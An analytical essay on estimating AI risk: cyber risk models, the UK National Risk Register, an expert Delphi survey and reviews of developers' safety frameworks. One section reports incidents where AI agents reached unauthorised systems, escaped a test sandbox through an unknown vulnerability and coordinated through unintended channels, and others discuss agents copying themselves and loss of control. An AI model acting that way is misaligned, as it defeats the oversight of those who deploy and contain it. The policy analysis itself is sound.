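SaferAI's later work tries to estimate that link for cybercrime. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capability scores should go into a risk model that outputs a likelihood and an amount of harm. They criticise developers for stopping at the scores, and existing attempts to estimate risk for neglecting how one step in a scenario affects the chance of the next.

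SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers break the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

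They first estimate the four factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on past cases and reports about criminal groups. They then estimate how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI model with a particular score on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. An invented example shows how the changes combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 75 |
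| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| Yearly damage | $50 million | $225 million |

A plain matrix would not show this increase. Criminals would almost certainly succeed at least once a year with or without AI, so the likelihood grade would be the highest possible in both cases. The damage per attack doesn't change, so the severity grade would also stay the same. The model shows that total damage rises 4.5 times and that more frequent attacks contribute more to the rise than a better success rate does.

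For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Repeating this with experts for every model would take a lot of time, so the researchers also used language models to simulate experts. One human expert checked all the language models' estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems at the time increased the total risk. Across all nine, there appeared to be no consistent pattern in whether AI helped amateurs or skilled attackers more, and no single factor explained most of the increase. AI helped most with getting into a target's systems, running malicious code there, and doing damage at the end of an attack.

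### How wide the ranges get

The experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor. The researchers combined the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together. This produces a spread of possible yearly damage instead of a single figure.

Even when experts are fairly confident about every factor, the range for the total damage can still be wide. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of the four factors in the $50 million estimate for attacks without AI lies between a third of their best guess and three times it. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the damage is 81-fold, from about $5.6 million (a ninth of the best guess) to $450 million (nine times it).

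The range would be much wider if the errors were correlated. An expert who overestimates criminals' skill might overestimate how many groups exist, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. If all four errors always moved together, the range would run from about $600,000 to $4 billion. Touzet and colleagues object to models that ignore the links between steps because wrongly treating the factors as independent makes the result look much more certain than it should.

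Murray and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. The disagreement also grew as the hacking tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models, which matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

The language models' estimates were less uncertain than the human experts', but not necessarily more accurate. They closely matched the experts' estimates for probabilities but were often much lower for quantities, so they predicted a lower total risk. If the language models also gave low estimates for the other eight risk models, where no group of human experts estimated the effects of AI, those risk models may understate the danger. SaferAI could check this by having human experts make the estimates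 for a second risk model.

Comparisons between estimates can be more reliable than the estimates themselves. If the experts put the damage per attack at $5 million when it is really $10 million, both totals in the earlier example are half what they should be, but AI still increases the damage by a factor of 4.5. Murray and colleagues are right to emphasise such comparisons, but the totals are still needed to judge whether a risk exceeds a tolerance set in dollars.

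The test scores have the same problem as open-ended top grades. Once a model can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, a more capable model can't score any higher, so both get the same estimate of risk. SaferAI would have to keep adding harder tests and asking experts to interpret the new scores.

Even so, the approach fixes more of a plain matrix's faults than the other proposals do. It uses real quantities, shows the uncertainty and can add up the harm from frequent attacks. Its remaining weakness is that much of the input is guesswork. Murray and colleagues defend publishing the guesses on much the same grounds as the MIRI essay, but publishing them helps only if someone later checks them against what happened.

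Nobody has settled how to do that check. Jackson and colleagues, who include several of the SaferAI researchers, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and listed validation among the main open questions. They also discuss Bayesian networks, which represent how the chance of one event depends on others and can update an estimate with new evidence. Murray and colleagues already use such networks, but experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated figures for all the connections.

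Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. This would give someone without a product to sell a chance to challenge the estimates. Touzet and colleagues also point out that industries such as nuclear power and aviation combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain failures. AI developers can't yet offer similar guarantees because they don't fully understand how their models work.

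### Common tiers for all developers

If each company chooses its own risk tolerance, one could accept ten times as much risk as another. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed common risk tiers that would address this, for example by sorting AI systems according to expected harm.

Common tiers would keep two companies from using "high" to mean different things. They would also require less precision than a full risk model, because a developer would only need to know which tier a system belongs in. The tiers don't include a method for determining this, but developers could use the other proposals to do so. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* lists assigning systems to tiers as one use for its risk levels.

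Wide ranges would still make it unclear which tier a system near a boundary belongs in. Suppose the middle tier covers expected damage of $10–100 million a year, and a developer's best guess for a system is $50 million, with the same ninefold uncertainty in each direction as before. The best guess puts the system in the middle tier, but the average over the whole range is about $120 million, which puts it in the top tier. The average is higher because the possible losses above the best guess are much larger than those below it. The rules would have to specify which figure to use, or developers could choose the one that requires fewer safeguards.

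Tiers based on expected harm could also put a fairly likely moderate loss and a very unlikely catastrophe in the same tier, a weakness they share with a tolerance stated as likelihood times severity. A company can insure against a moderate loss and learn from it, but safeguards against a catastrophe have to work the first time. A tier system could handle this by separately limiting the probability of the largest losses, although experts find those probabilities the hardest to estimate.

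## AI in national risk registers and expert surveys

Governments have to weigh likely moderate losses against unlikely catastrophes when they choose between flood barriers, vaccine stockpiles and cyber defences, and some publish the comparison as a national risk register. The United Kingdom's current register grades 95 risks on a likelihood-severity matrix, but AI is not one of them. In a 2026 survey, however, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

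### How the UK register grades a risk

The UK government assesses the most serious risks to the country in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The public version is the *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026. It covers emergencies that would affect the whole country, whereas a company's risk register covers the company's own systems.

Each risk belongs to one government department, which writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. This is the worst plausible version of the risk after the department discounts highly unlikely extremes. For example, in the "disease X" scenario in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), an unknown pathogen causes a pandemic and up to half the population falls ill. In the river flooding scenario, a two-week flood in a large urban area cuts off electricity and telecommunications for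 several weeks.

The department then grades the scenario on two scales:

| Grade | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and the environment. The grade depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so doing little harm to international order doesn't lower the grade of a flood that kills many people. Expert panels with independent chairs review the results, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

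This matrix is better than most that companies use for AI. Each likelihood grade has a numerical range, and in the three middle grades the upper limit is five times the lower limit. The department grades the likelihood of the specific scenario it has described rather than of any flood or pandemic, so it avoids pairing the likelihood of a common event with the severity of its rarest outcome. The guide also doesn't multiply the likelihood and severity grades.

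The top impact grade has no upper limit, as is usual. Disease X and a failure of the drinking water supply are in the same cell (catastrophic impact, 5–25% likelihood), so readers can't tell from the matrix which would be worse.

### Two time periods on one grid

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) assesses likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyberattacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. It nevertheless plots both kinds of risk on one matrix and describes the shared scale as allowing "like-for-like comparison".

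The matrix can make an accident look more likely than an equally likely attack, because it grades attacks on their chance over two years and accidents on their chance over five. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance that criminals use an AI agent to shut down a regional power network, and a 0.5% chance that an agent shuts it down by itself while carrying out a harmless task. Either event would leave the same homes without power. The attack has a 0.9975% chance over two years, so its likelihood grade is 2. The accident has about a 2.5% chance over five years, so its grade is 3. The government could solve this problem by publishing a yearly chance for every risk.

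For malicious risks, departments assess attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three into one percentage likelihood. AI can change at least the last two, by helping less skilled attackers and by creating new weaknesses in organisations that rely on it. A department can therefore include AI's effect in the likelihood of a cyberattack without listing AI as a risk.

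Because the scale groups likelihoods into bands, AI can have a large effect on a risk without changing its published grade. If AI raised the likelihood of a cyberattack from 6% to 24%, for example, the attack would stay at grade 4.

### Where AI appears

The government separates acute risks from chronic ones. Acute risks are discrete events, such as a major fire, that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses chronic risks outside the register.

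The 2026 National Risk Register added several risks related to technology, including a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a large failure of digital systems like the global IT outage of July 2024, and two kinds of disruption to data infrastructure. The Cabinet Office announced another, democratic interference, in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). AI could contribute to any of these risks. Whenever the government updates the register, departments must provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI affect the acute ones.

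The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 risks and gives AI its own entry. Officials wrote the entries from published research, government scenarios and workshops about possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect one another. The AI entry describes biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, help for criminals and a possible arms race between countries. It links AI to acute risks such as cyberattacks and attacks with biological weapons. The entry has no likelihood or impact grade, and it doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control.

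In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such loss-of-control scenarios. The responsible minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that they were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He did not give their likelihood or impact.

| Document | Treatment of AI | Grades |
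|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | A factor in other risks, such as cyberattacks | For those other risks only |
| Chronic Risks Analysis | An entry of its own | None |
| Science department's AI risk register | All AI risks to the UK, including loss of control | None in the minister's answer |

The government has given two reasons for keeping chronic risks out of the main register. First, emergency planners find the register easier to use without them, a reason the Cabinet Office already gave for the 2023 edition. Second, officials consider traditional probability-based assessments less effective for systemic, enduring risks.

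The second reason is convincing for much of what AI might do. For example, there is no good way to estimate the chance that AI erodes trust in public institutions within five years, because nobody can specify the day on which that would have happened. A written account of how trust might decline is more useful than a 3 on a likelihood scale.

### Whether "chronic" is the right label

The label is much less convincing for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In September 2026, the AI minister told Parliament about incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had reported over the summer. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) describes agents gaining access to real systems they were not supposed to reach. One agent exploited an unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds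 of agents coordinated through unintended channels over several days.

These were discrete events, and one led the institute to stop all relevant activity and investigate. Similar events would meet the government's definition of an acute risk if they were large enough to need a national response.

Narayan added that all the incidents began in testing or development environments, some of which the testers had set up wrongly or deliberately run with weaker safeguards. He thought that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The incidents therefore show that agents can get out of a poorly secured test, but they don't show that agents could cause a national emergency. However, he also reported that the affected organisations had met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions, so good ordinary defences may not be enough.

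The government is now preparing for such an emergency and has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments usually plan for. It also announced work on reporting near misses, which could eventually provide some of the data needed to estimate likelihood.

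A defender of the current arrangement could reply that the register doesn't need a separate entry for every cause, because the government plans for consequences that many risks share. For example, a hospital that loses power needs a generator whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI agent caused the outage, and the register already includes power cuts.

That works for generators, but part of the response depends on the cause. If an agent has copied itself to servers in several countries, somebody has to find and shut down every copy, and the AI's developer may need to help. Preparing for storms doesn't teach anyone how to do this. An entry for power cuts also doesn't cover simultaneous failures in power, water and telecommunications caused by one agent attacking all three.

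Spreading AI across other entries also makes its total effect hard to see. Suppose six independent risks each have a 1.2% chance of happening in the relevant period, and AI doubles each chance to 2.4%. All six stay in the 1–5% band, so the matrix doesn't change, but the chance that at least one happens rises from about 7% to about 14%.

The government treats climate change as a chronic risk but has separate entries for heatwaves and floods in the register. It could likewise keep AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis and add an acute scenario for a serious incident involving autonomous agents.

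### Choosing the scenario

Writing that scenario would be harder than writing one for a heatwave, because the government would have to decide how bad an incident it could reasonably expect. The chances and impact grades below are invented:

| What the agents do | Chance in five years | Likelihood grade | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt one hospital group's bookings for a week | 30% | 5 | Limited |
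| Disable card payments across the country for three days | 2% | 3 | Significant |
| Disrupt power, water and telecommunications for weeks | 0.1% | 1 | Catastrophic |

All three rows could describe the same risk. A department that discounts the last row as a highly unlikely extreme will record a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4, while one that keeps it will record a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. Both would be following the method, because the guide doesn't set a minimum probability for a scenario to count.

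Pandemic planning shows that the choice of scenario can have serious consequences. Before 2023, the published scenario was for an influenza-like illness. The government assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases, but then it faced COVID-19. It now considers all five routes by which a disease can spread, and has begun using several scenarios to assess the impact of some risks.

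The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* supports this change. The Cabinet Office commissioned the academy in January 2021 to review the method behind the classified assessment. The academy recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty and understand the broad impacts of a risk. For AI agents, that would mean publishing all three rows of the table, so planners could prepare for payment failures without forgetting the rarer and much worse case.

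In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021, a House of Lords committee criticised the government's risk assessment more broadly, for being too secretive and for dealing poorly with rare but extreme events. The government now describes its approach to the register as "transparent by default", though it still withholds some highly sensitive risks. Its handling of AI falls short of that standard, because outsiders know that the science department has considered loss of control, but the minister's answer included no scenario or grade for them to challenge.

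Boyd and Wilson (2023), in *Risk Analysis*, used a set of example risks to show that a national risk ranking depends on the time horizon, the choice of scenario, the decision rule and how heavily the assessors discount future harm. They also argued that national assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks, including threats to humanity's survival, and that these risks would matter a great deal even under conservative assumptions.

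Their point about assumptions applies directly to AI, as the two time periods and three agent scenarios show. The point about omissions is also fair, but somebody has to estimate the likelihood of the largest risks to add them to a matrix. There are no past cases to count, so the estimates have to rely on expert judgement.

### Asking 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides such estimates for 24 AI risks, from privacy loss to weapons. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from universities, companies and governments. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise.

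For each risk, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of picking a single likelihood and a single severity. Their estimates covered the five years to late 2030 under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

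This format solves the problem in the agent example because an expert can record the minor, serious and catastrophic versions of a risk together. It also gives more information than most of the formats in the EU Code of Practice.

The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
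| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or countries racing to release AI before it is safe.

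### What the average hides

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same average severity, 3.49, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities were about 30% more likely to cause a catastrophe. The table below shows how this can happen. Its catastrophe figures come from the survey, and the rest are invented to give that average.

| Level of harm | Dangerous capabilities | Competitive dynamics |
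|---|---|---|
| 1 (negligible) | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 33.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 (catastrophic) | 21.5% | 16.6% |

Competitive dynamics has a smaller chance of catastrophe, but a larger chance of level 4 harm and a smaller chance of negligible harm. Averaging the severity levels lets these differences offset each other, which is a known problem with doing arithmetic on ordinal grades. The survey collected enough information to avoid this problem.

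The confidence intervals for these two risks overlap a good deal, so the gap between 21.5% and 16.6% could be partly due to chance. False information is a clearer example because its average severity is only 0.05 below that of dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is almost nine percentage points lower. A government that ranked the five risks by average severity would see hardly any difference between them.

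The average also makes safeguards look less useful than the experts thought they were. With pragmatic mitigations, average severity fell by only 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk. But the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies, because the survey described the mitigations in a single sentence.

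Even the probabilities are averages across people. A figure of 21.5% could mean that nearly every expert said about 20%, or that half said 1% and the other half said 42%. The second case would suggest a fundamental disagreement that a government should investigate.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe in the survey could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of civilisation to something like democracy or privacy. The scale covered ten areas of harm, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study. The researchers give these thresholds for the top three levels:

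| Level | Deaths or casualties | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion don't fit any severity level. The computer worm in earlier sections, which would do €10–50 billion of damage, falls in this gap. The full scale is in a supplementary file, so the mistake could be in the paper's summary rather than in the scale the experts saw. If the experts saw the gap, some may have counted a $20 billion loss as severe and others as catastrophic. The second group would then report a higher chance of catastrophe even if both groups expected the same events.

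The exchange rate between money and lives matters more. If losing $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, each death is equivalent to $100,000. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* mostly equates one death with $10 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths. A risk can therefore reach the survey's catastrophic level much more easily through financial losses than through deaths.

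This affects how to read the results for slow economic harms. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of annual world output. Even with pragmatic mitigations, the experts estimated an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment. That is a far more modest claim if they were thinking of lost income around the world than if they were thinking of a million deaths.

The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They note that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, perhaps because money is easy to count, and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. For instance, permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They reasonably argue that they needed a common scale to compare such different harms, and they based theirs on the best existing scales they could find.

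If the survey had recorded which kind of harm each expert had in mind, readers could have separated the chance of mass death from the chance of a large financial loss.

One of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves, did not fit any of the scale's ten areas, so experts were told to adapt the column on human rights. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The finding that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations, is therefore weaker for this risk than for the others.

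### How to use a 10% estimate

The researchers warn against combining the survey's figures as if the 18 risks were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some are the same event under different names. They point out that an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies might be the reason for its early release. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 figures described a single disaster.

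The experts may also be too pessimistic. The researchers concede that some biases may inflate the estimates, and report that the results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That agreement is loose enough to allow a figure of about 2%, a tenth of 21.5%, which would move the risk from likelihood grade 4 to grade 3 on the UK scale. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these are hard to compare with the survey because at least one tournament used a threshold of around 800 million deaths.

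The panel's priorities were also less clear-cut than the severity ranking. When the researchers asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 27% of respondents picked it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

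According to the paper, "many" risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The summary on MIT's website has "most established" instead of "many". But whether a risk is intolerable depends on what somebody could do about it as well as on its grade. The UK register gives disease X a 5–25% chance of causing a catastrophe over the same period, and the government responds by preparing for it, since it can't prevent a virus from evolving. It does have the power to stop a company from releasing an AI model, so the same probability can justify much stricter action for AI.

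The government also cannot copy the survey's figures into its matrix, because the survey measured harm to the world and the register measures harm to the UK. Copying the likelihood and severity figures unadjusted would put dangerous capabilities in the same cell as disease X. But if a $100 billion loss were spread across countries in proportion to the size of their economies, the UK would bear about $3 billion of it.

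Several of the survey's risks are ongoing conditions rather than events. A race between companies can make an accident more likely, but planners can't write a worst-case scenario for "competitive dynamics" as they can for a flood. This supports the UK's decision to treat some AI risks as chronic. The survey would be more useful to a national register if its questions covered specific events, such as a cyberattack by autonomous agents that cuts power to a million homes for a week.

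Another 2026 survey has a similar problem with its central question. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported that dozens of current and former US officials saw at least a 10% chance of humans losing control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked for the Defense Department. Their concern is notable because many would know how governments handle emergencies. But "losing control" could describe the agents that briefly escaped from tests over the summer or a system that nobody could ever switch off. These outcomes belong at opposite ends of a severity scale, and a 10% chance would be surprisingly low for a brief escape but alarming for a permanent loss of control.

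## How reviewers have judged the rigour of these uses

An estimate such as "a 10% chance" is hard to check if the outcome is undefined, and reviewers have found this fault in many AI risk assessments. The reviewers use different checklists, but six tests cover most of what they look for.

| Test | A use passes if |
|---|---|
| Defined scales | Every grade has a number or a written description, and likelihood covers a stated period |
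| Combining rule | The same two ratings always produce the same level of risk |
| Traceable evidence | An outsider can trace each rating to a test, a record or a stated assumption |
| Visible uncertainty | The result shows how far it could be wrong |
| Link to decisions | The organisation has stated in advance what each result will lead to |
| Agreement between raters | People who assess the same risk separately reach similar ratings |

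A use can pass all six and still give wrong ratings, but outsiders then have a good chance of finding the mistake. For example, NVIDIA's formula is explicit enough for a reader to work out that its example score of 49 is impossible. Nobody could check Cohere's "medium to high" in this way, because Cohere doesn't define the words.

Reviewers have paid the least attention to agreement between raters. This gap is serious because ISO/IEC 42001 requires repeated assessments to give comparable results, and the *Farsight* raters agreed little more than they would have by chance.

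### SaferAI's marks for twelve developers

The most detailed review is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which marks twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. For each criterion, the reviewers gave one of seven marks, with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. They gave higher marks for firm promises than for phrases such as "may consider". One researcher gave the initial marks for governance, another gave those for the other three areas, and two more checked all the marks for consistency.

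The twelve include G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and Magic, a start-up that develops AI for writing software.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
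| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| NAVER | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

A company that matched the best-scoring developer on each criterion would score 54% overall, with 75% in governance but only 39% in risk analysis. SaferAI suggests that developers could adopt board committees and internal audits from banks, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That is plausible, but a low maximum score could also mean that some criteria require practices developers have considered and rejected.

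The overall score is a poor measure of how well a developer handles likelihood and severity. Only three criteria directly concern how likely a harm is, and together they make up about 5% of the total. One covers giving priority to severe and probable risks, and the other two cover including probabilities in the risk tolerance. Anthropic comes first overall mainly because of its marks for governance and risk treatment. On risk analysis, it ties with Google DeepMind and xAI and trails OpenAI and Meta.

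### Tolerances without probabilities

Every developer scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Meta came first with 22%.

The tolerance itself makes up 80% of this score, split equally between a description in words, the use of probabilities, and a full statement of probability and severity in numbers. The other 20% is for the process of setting the tolerance, such as consulting the public. Meta got 75%, 10% and 0% on the three parts and nothing for the process, which gives about 23% ((75 + 10 + 0) ÷ 3 × 0.8), though SaferAI reports 22%. A developer with a perfect description in words and nothing else would get only 27%.

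The low scores are therefore mostly due to missing probabilities. Several developers describe the harm they want to prevent. xAI, for example, refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But it doesn't state how likely such a disaster would have to be before it held back a model, so a regulator can't tell whether xAI would accept a yearly chance of 0.01% or 5%. This is probably the study's most important finding, because nobody can use a risk estimate to make a decision until someone has set a limit on acceptable risk.

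Developers also have a legal reason to be vague. As SaferAI points out, California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" if the company never defined the word.

SaferAI also found that no developer publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models, which trace the steps from a user's request to the damage. Cohere's ratings are consistent with this finding because they cover whole harms, such as malware, rather than those steps. But they contradict SaferAI's broader claim, elsewhere in the study, that no developer publishes such scores "for prioritizing identified risks".

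### How far to trust the marks

SaferAI graded companies on their documents rather than their conduct. A company with careful internal procedures but a brief framework will therefore score badly, and one that breaks its promises can still score well. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which promised to share test results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model and its tests).

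The study's criteria also come from SaferAI. They are drawn from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Campos, Papadatos and Murray co-wrote, as they did the study. Readers who agree with the Frontier Model Forum that developers should rely on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve may find the marks too harsh. But the main findings don't depend on these criteria, because anyone can check whether a framework pairs a harm with a maximum probability, whether or not they think it should.

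SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. SaferAI discloses this, but it is still a conflict of interest. Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI researchers, argue that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it.

Small differences between the scores mean little. The reviewers revised their marks until few disagreements remained, but they published no measure of their initial disagreement. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. If the reviewers had given Meta's commitment to stop development the next mark down, 25% instead of 50%, Meta would have lost about 0.8 percentage points, roughly its whole lead.

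Some of SaferAI's arithmetic is also wrong. It gives NAVER 15% for its risk indicators, but the three marks behind that figure are 10%, 0% and 0%, and their weighted average is 4.5%. Correcting this minor error would lower NAVER's overall score by about half a percentage point. Readers can find the error only because SaferAI published every mark.

At least four of the twelve scores are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and NAVER have issued new versions of their frameworks in 2026. New versions aren't always clearer. One of Google's thresholds used to give a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example, but in 2025 Google replaced it with one that mentions only "substantially accelerating" progress, and SaferAI lowered Google's marks for defining thresholds.

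### Where another index disagrees

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover current harms and information sharing as well as risk assessment. It gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+, whereas SaferAI ranks Meta higher. SaferAI attributes such differences to the wider range of evidence in other reviews. That can't be the whole explanation, because the institute also grades Google DeepMind slightly higher on safety frameworks alone, with a C against Meta's C-. The timing may also matter, because the institute published its grades in July 2026, after Meta had revised its framework.

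The two organisations also differ on xAI. SaferAI found that no developer sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a minimum refusal rate, and gave xAI 0% on that criterion. But a comparison table by the Future of Life Institute shows that xAI's 2025 framework sets one by requiring its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which amounts to a refusal rate above 95%.

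xAI doesn't tie this figure to a threat scenario or a particular safeguard, as the institute notes, but SaferAI's mark of 0% is still too low, because that mark is for something a framework doesn't mention at all. However, the figure is not a level of risk. If people asked 100,000 restricted questions a year, xAI's models could answer almost 5,000 and still meet the standard, and the standard doesn't show how much harm those answers could do.

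### From test results to risk

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), by a group led by the University of Oxford, looks more closely at the gap between what developers test and how much risk they run. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards, including ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and the risk standard for medical devices, but does not grade the frameworks.

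Reviewers found that capability thresholds tend to be "only implicitly connected to risk". Developers rarely explain why they chose a threshold, how a test result translates into a likelihood or a severity, or how they combine results from several tests. It is also unclear whether a company's tiers for different dangers represent similar levels of risk. In an invented example, a model rated "critical" for biology might create a 0.01% yearly chance of a million deaths, while one rated "critical" for hacking might create a 1% yearly chance of 100 deaths. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year for the first model and one for the second.

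Following the standards more closely would only partly solve this, because ISO/IEC 23894 leaves each organisation to choose its own scales and the rule for combining them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* also credits developers with practices that general standards lack. Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, first run a limited check for warning signs and do fuller tests only if they find some, which lets them concentrate on the most worrying models.

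*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the later survey that Ziosi also led, addresses how companies express risk once they have estimated it. Ziosi and colleagues accept that numerical scores are easy to compare and combine, but warn that they can hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports, especially when a company uses them to compare very different dangers. They want estimates that don't encourage "premature closure around simplified risk scores". A committee that sees a score of 12 in a risk register may move on without asking whether the assessors disagreed, or whether the score describes only one of several ways the harm could happen.

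The warning applies particularly to residual ratings. Many AI safeguards are too new to have a record of working in real conditions, so nobody can document their reliability as engineers do in older industries.

*Open Problems* deliberately offers no solutions, so it doesn't establish that companies should give up scores. It does give a good example of linking risk levels to decisions, from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The usual approach to risks between two such limits is to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. A matrix could use the same three zones if its likelihood grades were defined by numerical probabilities.

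### Would a more elaborate estimate be better?

Jackson and colleagues write in their workshop paper that more elaborate estimates can be less reliable. A risk model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current risk models treat the quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Workshop participants doubted that the available data could support very detailed risk models, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

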